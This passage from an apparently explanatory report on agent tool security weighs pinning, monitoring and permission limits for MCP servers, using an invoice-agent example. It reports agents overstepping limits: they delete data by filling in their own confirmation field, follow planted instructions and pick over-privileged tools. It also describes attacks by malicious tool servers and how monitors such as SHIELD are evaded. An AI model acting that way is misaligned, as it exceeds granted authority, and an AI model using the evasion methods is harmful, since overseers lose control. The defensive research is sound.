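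The settings need checking because some are weaker than they look. By default, recent versions of pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, won't install a release less than a day old unless no older one fits the request. Santos-Grueiro recommends setting the waiting period explicitly, which removes this exception. npm and uv, the tools behind the npx and uvx launch commands, also offer waiting periods, but a company should test that the setting applies to the command that starts its MCP server.

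These figures are good evidence that waiting works against fast attacks on popular packages. They are weaker evidence about slow attacks, because researchers can count only the attacks that somebody has found. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents in support of the three-day default, but accepts that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer or a compromised build system. The best-known cases also involve packages such as axios, which has over 100 million downloads a week. An MCP server package with a few hundred users gets far less scrutiny, and a week may pass without anyone examining it.

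The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on other people installing a new release and suffering any attack. If everyone waited seven days, there would be fewer victims to raise the alarm. That is a fair criticism of relying on victims, but automated scanners and researchers can inspect a release on the registry without using it. The registry can also impose the delay itself, so that nobody has to install the release first. The community-run server gem.coop offers a 48-hour delay on new Ruby packages.

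### Security fixes that arrive late

The usual objection to pinning is that it keeps out repairs as well as attacks. If version 1.4.1 of the email package has a known hole and version 1.4.2 closes it, the department stays exposed while it waits, and attackers can also read the security notice.

Defenders of waiting periods reply that urgent fixes can skip the wait. By default, Dependabot waits three days before opening ordinary version updates, but it opens updates that fix a known vulnerability immediately. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts the wait when a security advisory affects the installed version. Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, lets a developer set the waiting period to zero for a single installation.

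This answers much of the objection to waiting but less of the objection to pinning. The faster route is available only if someone has published an advisory, so a fix that a supplier releases without one is not exempt from the wait. Someone must also approve the fix, and earlier research that Tanaka and colleagues review found that developers left a significant portion of Dependabot's security updates unmerged. A company that pins a package therefore needs a named person who follows its advisories and can approve an upgrade the same day.

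Rules based on how a developer published a release can also block a genuine fix. An optional setting in pnpm blocks any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a vulnerability in an old version line by publishing version 6.3.1 by hand. It lacked the signed build record that newer releases had, so pnpm blocked it as a "possible package takeover". When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with this setting on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of that release.

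He found 994 public code repositories that had exempted semver 6.3.1 by its exact version, which lets in the reviewed fix without exempting anything else. Another 290 had exempted whole packages. Exempting all of axios would admit both the maintainers' release 0.30.3 and the attacker's 0.30.4.

The objection is weaker for hosted tools. When the email provider fixes a security hole in its own server, every customer gets the fix at once, whatever definitions they have pinned. Pinning causes a problem only if the fix also changes the tool's inputs so much that calls based on the old definition fail.

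### Which changes trigger a review

Re-approval reliably catches changes to a tool's definition if the client compares the complete definition before the model reads it. It catches package changes if the pin also covers the package's libraries. It does not ensure that the reviewer then makes the right decision.

Re-approval triggered by hash changes misses behaviour changes on a hosted server, because the provider can replace the code without changing any hash. Acharya and Gupta list this among the open problems for MCP security.

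The software cannot detect a change of operator unless the tool's definition or package also changes. If another company buys the email supplier, it may also acquire the signing key, and its signatures will be valid. The accounts department can still suspend the approval when it receives notice of a sale or a new subcontractor.

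## The case for continuous monitoring

Re-approval depends on software detecting a change in a tool's definition or package. A hosted email tool could start altering invoices, or its supplier could be sold, without any such change. Continuous monitoring may catch both, because the company keeps checking the tool's definitions, calls and responses, or its supplier, for as long as the tool is in use.

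Defenders also like that monitoring need not delay updates. The supplier can repair its server at noon, and the agent can use the repaired tool a minute later. If something goes wrong, the company has a record of what the tool received and returned.

Companies use the term "continuous monitoring" for three different practices. Some subscribe to security ratings for their suppliers, some record every call their agents make, and others compare a tool's current responses with its earlier ones. Each practice covers changes that the other two miss, so an auditor who hears that a company monitors its tools continuously still needs to know what it monitors.

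### Watching the supplier

A company can monitor a tool's supplier by reading breach notices and new audit reports, following news of mergers, and perhaps paying a ratings firm to assess the supplier's internet-facing systems from outside. The accounts department might learn this way that its email supplier has a new owner or has had a break-in.

Continuous monitoring is the most direct way to notice an operator change, and Hu, Levi and colleagues found that measurements from outside have some value in predicting breaches. But a rating describes a company rather than a tool. The email supplier could have an excellent rating on the day it adds a harmful sentence to its tool's description, and a free package by a single developer may have no company to rate. Breach notices are also limited, because a supplier has to discover a breach before it can tell anyone.

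### What financial regulators expect

Bank regulators made an official case for monitoring before MCP existed. They reason that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to an outside firm, and that the risks can change during the relationship.

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which states that banks should monitor a supplier for as long as the relationship lasts. Monitoring can be "periodic or continuous", with more of it where a supplier supports riskier activities, but the agencies set no interval. Typical monitoring activities are reading reports on the supplier's performance, meeting its representatives and testing the bank's own controls. The guidance also lists 14 things a bank typically considers, including the supplier's finances, key staff, subcontractors and response to incidents.

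A relationship can exist without a contract or payment, so the guidance could cover a free MCP server that a bank connects to its agents. The guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners review how banks manage their suppliers.

In September 2026 the agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a less detailed replacement for the current guidance that omits the list of monitoring factors, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal also drops the category of "critical activities" and asks banks to concentrate on relationships that could cause material financial harm or a non-trivial breach of the law. Banks could leave low-risk suppliers, such as those that help with clerical tasks, out of their detailed inventories. A bank that classed its agent's email tool as clerical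 might then have no record that the tool handles customers' invoices.

The draft is also non-binding. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the agencies plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance only when the new version is final.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds financial firms, and Article 30 sets out what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Where a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have the right to monitor the supplier's performance "on an ongoing basis", with unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier of such a service must also report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed. For all technology services,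 the supplier must give notice before it changes where it provides the service or processes data.

Article 30 does not set how often a firm must use its right to monitor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) does, however, require the firm's management body to review its policy on these suppliers at least once a year and to make a specific role or senior manager responsible for monitoring the contracts. According to The Art of Service's compliance summary *DORA-Art.28*, firms must also report new technology arrangements to their regulator at least once a year.

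These duties cover some of the changes that can affect an agent's tool. If the email supplier moved its servers abroad, the bank would learn from the notice DORA requires of an operator change that no software check could detect. A subcontractor several steps removed is harder to follow, and DORA requires firms to assess whether long subcontracting chains would limit their ability to monitor critical services. But a supplier can reword a tool description without changing its location or its ability to deliver the service. A bank could follow the US guidance and DORA's contract rules without comparing today's tool definitions with last month's.

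Small banks may get help monitoring their suppliers. A term sheet from August, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), describes a proposed body that would certify suppliers for many banks at once. The law firm Clark Hill explains that this body would also monitor the suppliers to keep their certificates up to date. Each bank would still be responsible for its own monitoring.

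### Watching traffic at a gateway

A gateway between the client and the server can record each tool list, call and response, so the company can look for anything unusual. In Microsoft's bank-details example, the call with the invoice summary attached would be unusually long, because the tool normally receives the details of one vendor. The gateway can also run the re-approval check on definitions.

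A gateway can't track data beyond the server. If the email provider sends a blind copy of each invoice from its own machines, the copy never crosses the company's network. A local server can also open its own connection to the internet, which a gateway that handles only MCP messages won't detect. To catch that connection, the company would also need to monitor the machine's general network traffic.

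False information is another problem. A security program can search a response for hidden instructions or a password, but a wrong account balance looks the same as a correct one.

The company also needs usable records, which MCP does little to provide. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, September 2026) credits MCP's July release with improving access control, because a company's IT team can now use its existing identity system to decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems. But MCP has no built-in standards for logging or for tracing a request through every program that handles it.

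Suppose a customer pays an invoice into a stranger's account. To find out how that happened, the accounts department needs the clerk's original request, the tool definition the model read, the fields it filled in, the server's response and a copy of the email that went out. These records may be split among the host, the gateway and the supplier, all in different formats. Without a common identifier, someone has to match them by timestamp. Duraphe thinks most companies assume they could reconstruct what an agent did and who authorized it, and discover during an incident that they can't.

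The Coalition for Secure AI lists insufficient logging and monitoring as one of twelve categories of threat to MCP systems. Until a standard exists, a company can have its gateway assign every request an identifier and store it with the user's name, the full call and response, and the hash of the tool definition in use at the time. This log will contain the invoices themselves, so it needs the same protection as the accounts.

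### Comparing a tool's responses with its earlier ones

The remaining practice, continuous monitoring, targets changes in behaviour. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested it against servers that behave honestly at first and later act against the agent. Its monitor, SHIELD, sits between the agent and the server. SHIELD has no independent source of correct answers, so it builds a baseline from a tool's early responses in a session and checks later responses against it.

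An accounts department's agent might use an outside tool to look up unpaid bills. Each response would list several bills, each with a number, an amount, a due date and a note on who may see it. SHIELD checks a new response in up to three tiers, starting with the one that takes the least computation.

The structural tier flags a response that is empty when earlier ones had content, has a blank field that previously always had a value, or omits the bill the agent asked for. It also checks the response for field names that appear on a list of known warning signs. Together, these checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

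The statistical tier compares the response with the baseline in more detail. It flags amounts far outside the usual range, judged by the spread of the middle half of earlier values. It also flags new or missing fields, an unusual number of bills and irregular timing. If the tool normally lists five to ten bills with amounts in the hundreds, a single bill for 90,000 would probably trigger an alert, but a bill for 640 that should have been 460 probably would not.

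The semantic tier is meant for such errors. It gives a language model the new response, an earlier example, the agent's task and the item the agent requested. The model then judges the response clean, suspicious or compromised. Each check requires one model call. The check can run in the background to save time, but the agent may then act on a false response before the verdict arrives.

Every flag has a severity. If the severity reaches the level the company has chosen, SHIELD blocks the response and gives the agent an error message instead.

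### The TrustShiftProbe experiment

The test has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attack types and four domains: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and managing code repositories. The language model GPT-4o wrote the tasks and the true and false values needed to score them.

In each session, an agent worked on a task requiring several tool calls, up to a limit of 15. The server returned accurate responses until a fixed or random point, then began altering them. It never changed its tool definitions or permissions, so comparing hashes would not have detected the change.

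Some attacks withheld information, for instance by returning nothing or removing notes on how to handle sensitive data. Others falsified it, either abruptly or gradually. The rest were attempts to use the agent's trust in the tool to obtain secrets outside the tool's proper scope. All the leaks were simulated, with marker text in place of real secrets.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran six models as agents: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. They counted a session only if the agent had received an altered response. The attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

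Without SHIELD, attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these sessions on average, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. With SHIELD, the average fell to 42.7%. The improvement was statistically significant for every model but varied widely between domains.

| Domain | Attacks that succeeded without SHIELD | Attacks that succeeded with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
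| Navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Code repositories | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| All tasks | 69.5% | 42.7% |

These headline figures come from running the structural and statistical tiers with a medium severity threshold. Adding the language-model tier might improve on them but would require many more model calls.

This sort of monitoring barely helped with code repositories. Their responses are long and have many fields, so omissions are harder to spot and normal variation is larger. It is therefore likely to work better on tools that return short, regular records than on tools that return whole documents.

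### Attacks that SHIELD missed

SHIELD worked best against attacks in which the server had to change the shape or usual values of a response. The attack success rate fell from 90.8% to 43.1% for attacks that removed data-handling notes, and from 87.9% to 38.3% for abrupt reversals of meaning, such as changing "pass" to "fail". It fell less for gradual falsification, from 77.1% to 40.5%.

SHIELD did much worse when the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing. An agent might ask for one company's share price and receive another's. The number is real and the response is complete and consistent, so structural and statistical checks have little to detect. These attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time without SHIELD and 74.0% with it. In an accounts department, the equivalent would be an agent asking for one supplier's bank details and receiving another's.

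Rostamzadeh and colleagues treat this result as part of a limit on any monitor of this kind that lacks an outside source of truth. That seems too strong, because their own semantic tier compares the response with the item the agent requested, and their main results do not depend on that tier. Companies also often have such a source. The accounts department could check the bank details against its own supplier file.

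Attacks in which the server stopped providing data succeeded almost every time, with or without SHIELD. A monitor can detect the missing data but can't supply them. SHIELD does help by turning a confusing failure into a quick stop with a known cause. The scoring doesn't count this benefit, so some of the 42.7% are tasks that failed openly rather than false answers that went unnoticed.

Direct attempts to obtain secrets mostly failed even without a monitor. In one group of attacks, success rates ranged from 5.3% to 11.4% across the six models. In another, which gathered information in small pieces, they ranged from zero for GPT-5 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that silent sabotage is the main practical danger, because developers train models to resist suspicious instructions but the models accept a tool's data as fact.

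However, agents often passed on restricted data when the server left out the notes marking it as restricted, and those attacks succeeded about nine times in ten before SHIELD. Even an agent that resists every trick can send confidential data to a malicious tool because the task requires it.

### What a 7.7% false-positive rate would cost

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls on average. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this rate low, and it may be for a laboratory test. If the same rate applied at a company whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, nearly all of them honest, SHIELD would wrongly flag about 770 calls a day.

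At five minutes each, checking the day's false alarms would take 64 hours, a full working day for eight people. If ten of the day's calls were malicious and SHIELD caught all ten, only one alert in 78 would be genuine. Reviewers who see that many false alarms are likely to start dismissing alerts.

At the medium threshold, a flag also blocks the response, so each false alarm interrupts the agent's work. If false alarms occurred at random, they would interrupt about a third of five-call tasks and 70% of fifteen-call tasks. In practice, they would probably cluster around tools with irregular responses. Many other tasks would then run uninterrupted, but those tools could become almost unusable.

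The rate may not carry over. Within the study, it ranged from 1.0% to 15.5% depending on the type of attack in the session, which would mean 100 to 1,550 false alarms a day. A company could calibrate the monitor on its own tools or block only on the most severe flags, but the study leaves the high and low thresholds to future work. The study measured false alarms on calls made before the server turned malicious, so it doesn't show how SHIELD would treat an honest supplier that improves its tool. A new field in the response counts as an anomaly no matter who added it, so the monitor could hold back updates that advocates of monitoring want to let through.

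A company might therefore record and count alerts for a few weeks without blocking anything, then turn on blocking for the tools with steady responses and few false alarms.

### Learning a baseline from an honest server

SHIELD learns its baseline from honest responses, which an attacker unintentionally supplies by behaving well during the company's checks. But it learns a new baseline in each session. If the bill-lookup tool's provider changes its code overnight so that the first response the next morning is already false, SHIELD includes that response in the baseline. To catch this, a company would have to keep baselines from earlier sessions and compare them across days or versions. The study did not test this, and ordinary business changes over weeks would make the comparison noisier.

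An attacker who knows about the monitor can also change values gradually, so that each step may stay below the threshold. The simulated servers did not adapt to avoid SHIELD, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later research. They also disclose that they used their own classification of attacks to write the structural tier's list of warning signs. That tier may do less well against attacks they did not anticipate, although the statistical tier, which made most of the detections, does not use the classification.

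The experiment provides less evidence about trust than its name suggests. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes agents easier to deceive, and that agents would more easily refuse the same manipulation on the first call. They have not yet tested this by varying when the switch to false data happens while keeping everything else the same. An agent with no other source for a share price may well believe a false one on the first call too. This matters little to a company choosing a monitor, because the agents accepted the false data, whatever the reason.

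A larger gap is that all four domains consist mainly of looking things up, and none includes an irreversible action such as a payment. Rostamzadeh and colleagues expect such actions to increase the potential harm without introducing a new weakness. But SHIELD examines tools' responses, and some responses arrive only after the action is complete. The monitor can block a false balance from a lookup tool before the agent uses it, but by the time an email tool returns its confirmation, the email has already been sent.

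A provider that alters or copies invoices can return the same "sent" message as before. In that case, SHIELD would find no anomaly. The malicious Postmark package, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite as a real example of misplaced trust, caused harm through this kind of copying.

The accounts department can partly close this gap by checking results instead of confirmations. It could occasionally send a test invoice to its own mailbox and compare what arrives with what the agent sent. This would reveal an altered account number, provided the supplier did not recognize the test, but not a blind copy sent to someone else.

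## The case for limiting what a tool may do

A monitor such as SHIELD can miss a provider that quietly copies invoices, but permission limits work whether or not anyone notices the change. The company assumes that any approved tool may turn harmful and gives each one so little data and authority that the damage would be tolerable.

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that nobody can misuse a credential the agent doesn't have, however sophisticated the attack. Yet enterprise agents typically start with credentials for every tool their role might need. Similarly, Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the same malicious instruction does more harm through an agent that has more access, and that an agent without write access to protected data cannot delete it.

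This reasoning applies to all four kinds of change. If the accounts department's email tool has no access to payroll, it can't leak payroll data, even if its description is reworded, a bad package gets into it, the provider silently changes it on the server or the business is sold.

### Tokens, accounts and network destinations

A tool that acts on a company's data usually presents an access token, a string of characters that proves it has permission. If the token's OAuth scopes cover sending messages but not reading the mailbox, a malicious email provider can't use it to search old correspondence.

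The company can also make the token short-lived, so that a stolen copy stops working within an hour, for example. Expiry gives less protection against the approved supplier itself, which gets a fresh token at each renewal until someone withdraws the approval. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a further option in OAuth, which is to restrict a token to a named audience. A calendar service would then reject a token meant for the email service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required this check since June 2025.

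*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of action rather than the particular action a task requires. Permission to send email allows sending the October invoice, but it also allows sending the whole customer list to a stranger.

Giving the agent its own account sets a second limit. The clerk may be able to approve refunds and open personnel files, and an agent that uses her login can do the same. With a separate account, the agent gets only the access that invoicing requires, and the company can suspend it without locking the clerk out. The account should also have no access to backups. Matsuoka warns that recovery may fail if an attacker controls identities that can alter the backups.

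Delegation makes it harder to limit what a tool may do. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for tracking authority between agents, notes that OAuth tokens don't record who delegated what, and that the holder can't narrow a token's permissions before passing it on. An agent that delegates part of its work to a second agent may therefore give it more authority than the work needs.

Network limits apply to locally installed servers, which the company can run in a sandbox, but not to hosted tools, which run outside it. A sandbox around the email package, for example, lets it connect only to the mail service. A new version that tries to post invoices to an attacker's website then fails to connect, but one that adds a blind copy through the mail service still succeeds. Some coding agents already have controls of this kind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*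 (Yan, 2026) describes rules in Claude Code that allow, ask about or deny particular commands, web domains and MCP servers.

### Which calls the agent may make

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires, into five levels. A company can limit which tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use a tool, what arguments a call may contain, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a second agent receives.

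An allowlist of actions, like the one in ChatGPT's workspaces, works mainly at the first level. Allowing only read actions prevents deletions and payments, but not data theft.

Some hosts ask a person to approve each risky call, but many don't. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits and found that 32 had no approval step by default for an ordinary MCP call. They also examined destructive tools from the official registry, which can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run commands. They estimated that 90% of these tools had no confirmation step on the server's side either.

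About 9% of destructive tools accept a confirmation setting that the model can fill in itself, without involving a person. Yao and colleagues tested this by planting instructions to delete a note. When the planted text didn't mention the setting, the models still filled it in and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

If every host asked users to approve calls to any tool not declared read-only or non-destructive, the share of destructive host–tool pairings without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% among the 25 applications in the study. But the share of harmless pairings that prompt users would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Yao and colleagues also assume honest servers. A supplier that turned malicious could declare its email tool read-only and avoid the prompt.

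In a per-call policy check, a program outside the model decides whether each call may go out by comparing the tool's name and arguments with written rules. A poisoned tool description may persuade the model to attempt a forbidden call, but the program still applies the rules.

The Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software from Microsoft that was in public preview as of April 2026, works this way. It runs between the client and the servers. It first scans tool definitions for hidden instructions and imitation names, then applies the company's rules to each call and allows it, denies it or holds it for approval. It inspects the response before the model receives it, and logs the attempt, the decision and the outcome. In Microsoft's own measurements, checking a call against typical rules took less than a millisecond.

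Microsoft justifies the toolkit with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. A model given only written instructions to follow the rules violated policy 26.67% of the time. That is a good reason not to rely on instructions, but Microsoft's announcement gives no comparable figure with the toolkit in use. The toolkit also checks each call separately, so it could allow a lookup of bank details and then an email without connecting the two. Microsoft lists checks on whole sequences as future work.

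### A policy for the invoice agent

The accounts department could write its limits like this:

1. The agent may look up invoices only for the customer named in the clerk's request. It may not change or delete them.
2. It may send email only to an address in that customer's file, with one attachment, which must be that customer's invoice.
3. The subject and text must follow the department's template.
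4. The agent may send 60 emails a day. A supervisor must approve any more.
5. The email tool's token permits sending only and expires after an hour.
6. Every other call fails.

The program that enforces the first rule should take the customer's number from the clerk's request, because a misled model could supply a different one.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The clerk asks the agent to send the October invoice to the address on file | The email goes out |
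| A reworded description tells the agent to add a blind copy | The program blocks the call under rule 2 |
| A tool's response tells the agent to collect thirty other customers' invoices | The program blocks the lookups under rule 1 |
| A customer asks for the invoice at a new address | The program blocks the email until a clerk updates the file |
| The provider copies the invoice on its own server | Nothing stops it |
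| The provider replaces the bank account number before delivery | Nothing stops it |

In the new address case, the policy prevents the agent from handling a harmless request by itself. The policy also can't stop the misuse in the last two rows, because the provider received the invoice legitimately.

Even then, the policy reduces the loss. If the department sends 40 invoices a day and the provider copies them for ten working days, 400 invoices leak, and the total depends mainly on how long the copying continues. With access to the mailbox and the customer database, the provider could have taken years of records on the first afternoon.

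### Rules on where data may flow

A per-call check can compare an address with a list, but it can't easily trace where a sentence in an email came from. Data-flow rules track the source of information. FIDES, a system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), labels messages, tool arguments and outputs for confidentiality and integrity, and checks the labels before each call. In the accounts department, a label on one customer's invoice could bar its contents from emails to anyone else. The company has to do the extra work of labeling its data sources first.

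CaMeL first turns the user's request into a fixed program, then runs it under data-flow rules. Text in a tool's response can supply a value, such as an amount, but can't add a step. ROPE, a system from 2026, accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. If the user typed the recipient's address, the agent can send the email, but ROPE would normally reject an address that first appeared in a tool's response.

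### Progent's rules for each task

Hand-written rules suit a repetitive job like invoicing. For more varied work, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary software to enforce them.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

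Progent distinguishes updates that widen the agent's permissions from those that narrow them. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, makes the comparison. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account passes automatically. The rules for reading mail and posting to Slack need approval, and so would any rule for forwarding the inbox. Even if the planted text fools the model that writes the rules, someone can still refuse the change. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

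Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads during simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user in both tests by automatically approving every wider policy. When a person reviewed the policies in the AgentDojo tests, no attack succeeded.

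GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The remaining failures on ASB are still relevant because most involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and third-party suppliers write their own names and descriptions. Progent's model also reads the list of available tools when it writes the first policy, and Shi and colleagues assume that this list is trustworthy. A supplier that reworded its tool's description could therefore influence the rules from the start. Re-approving tool definitions would help close that gap.

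### What tighter limits cost in finished tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Its own benchmark has 60 open-ended shopping, software and everyday tasks, all of which require such a change. These tasks also include helpful third-party instructions, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

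On these tasks, Progent cut attack success with GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, completion fell from 52% to 25%. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four main models, because its fixed program couldn't adapt. Progent made small errors in assigning permissions, which accumulated until they blocked almost every useful tool.

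*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the defences against an attacker that rewrites its planted text after seeing which versions succeed. The table gives the results on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, for one older and one newer small model. DRIFT is another system that derives limits from the user's request.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded |
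|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

Completion rates here are for runs without an attack. Ma and colleagues ran the full evaluation only once, so gaps of a few points mean little. The newer model resisted most attacks without a defence, which left fewer for one to prevent.

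The difference between the systems was clearer on the open-ended AgentDyn tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent again reduced completion, from 47% without a defence to 7%, while ROPE kept it at 43% and cut attack success from 59% to 3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE reduced completion more, from 37% to 25%. These results suggest that tracking where a value came from can preserve more task completion than predicting which tools a task will need. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

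Even without a defence, attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was precise. With GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 32% of cases when the user specified the whole action and 79% when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. "Send Mr Ortiz his October invoice" is therefore safer than "deal with today's inbox", and it is easier to write a policy for.

*Beyond OAuth* reports that PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations from the user's request, allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call on the paper's own five-part benchmark. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

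In the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests, the tools carry out calls as asked, but the attacker's text arrives in the data they return. The tests are therefore good evidence about an agent misled by a poisoned response, but they don't measure what a dishonest email provider could do with the invoices it receives.

### False data and copies within the grant

Critics of permission limits point out that a tool can do harm without exceeding its permissions. A lookup tool can return the wrong bank details, and the agent may then make a payment that every rule allows. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the ToolMaze test, in which agents were worst at recovering from corrupted data that looked plausible and came without an error code. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that the evidence supporting a permitted call may be out of date.

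Defenders can partly answer this with a rule that limits the agent's actions. If the agent may pay only accounts in the department's own supplier file, false details from an outside tool can't redirect the money. Such a rule doesn't help when the outside tool is the only source of the information, as with a share price.

The best way to reduce the copying problem is to send less data. The department could email customers a notice that their invoice is ready and keep the invoice on its own website. The email provider would then see names and addresses but no amounts or bank details. Some tools can't work without the sensitive data, however. A translation service, for example, has to receive the contract it translates.

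### Broad grants and permissions that accumulate

Another objection is that companies won't keep permissions narrow, because broad ones save trouble. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives an example. Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces lists the scopes that authorize each operation. Where it lists several, any one is enough, and the developer chooses. A developer in a hurry can pick the broadest and avoid further permission errors.

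Few direct counts exist of the scopes that companies grant their agents, but related measurements suggest that narrow grants are not the norm. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live hosted MCP servers on the internet, of which 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) classed 46.4% of 6,137 MCP servers as vulnerable because they did not correctly enforce authorization at each call. In an older measurement of ordinary websites, 18.5% of OAuth deployments requested unnecessary scopes, according to *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025).

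Agents that have more privileges than a task needs often use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to use greater privileges only as a last resort. A company can prevent such choices more reliably by removing the more powerful tool.

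Tools also accumulate permissions. Shen and colleagues describe servers that request new scopes as they add features and keep the old ones after removing features. An attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the concern to several agents in one company. If one agent can read customer files and pass them to another that can email outsiders, the two can leak files that neither could leak alone.

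Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the excess within a single task. If *Aₜ* is the set of permissions an agent could use at step *t*, and *Pₜ* the set it needs at that step, the total excess is

Σₜ |*Aₜ* \ *Pₜ*|.

Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission instead expires at the end of its step, the total is 0.

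Yu and colleagues also tried this with a small model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail task. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing a planted request to send another message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission expired after use. The agent completed its required steps every time.

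The trial was tiny, and the expiring permissions relied on the researchers' own list of what each step needed. A company would have to write its own list, which is feasible for the invoice agent because the steps hardly vary. The company can also deal with the slower accumulation of permissions by letting each one expire after a few months unless the department requests it again.

### Who writes the rules

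Every new tool needs rules, and handling exceptions takes someone's time. Models can draft the rules, but *Trust Is Not a Score* cites research in which frontier models both left out permissions a task needed and granted ones it didn't. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids handwritten policies by deriving the smallest set of permissions from the structure of existing OAuth scopes, though the result can be only as precise as those scopes.

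Sorting tools into categories also saves work, because one rule can cover many tools. Yan had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools by their consequences, such as sending, deleting or spending. The model matched the human labels exactly for 69% of the tools and got the main action right for 90%. The set was deliberately hard, but the model worked only from the supplier's own definition of each tool.

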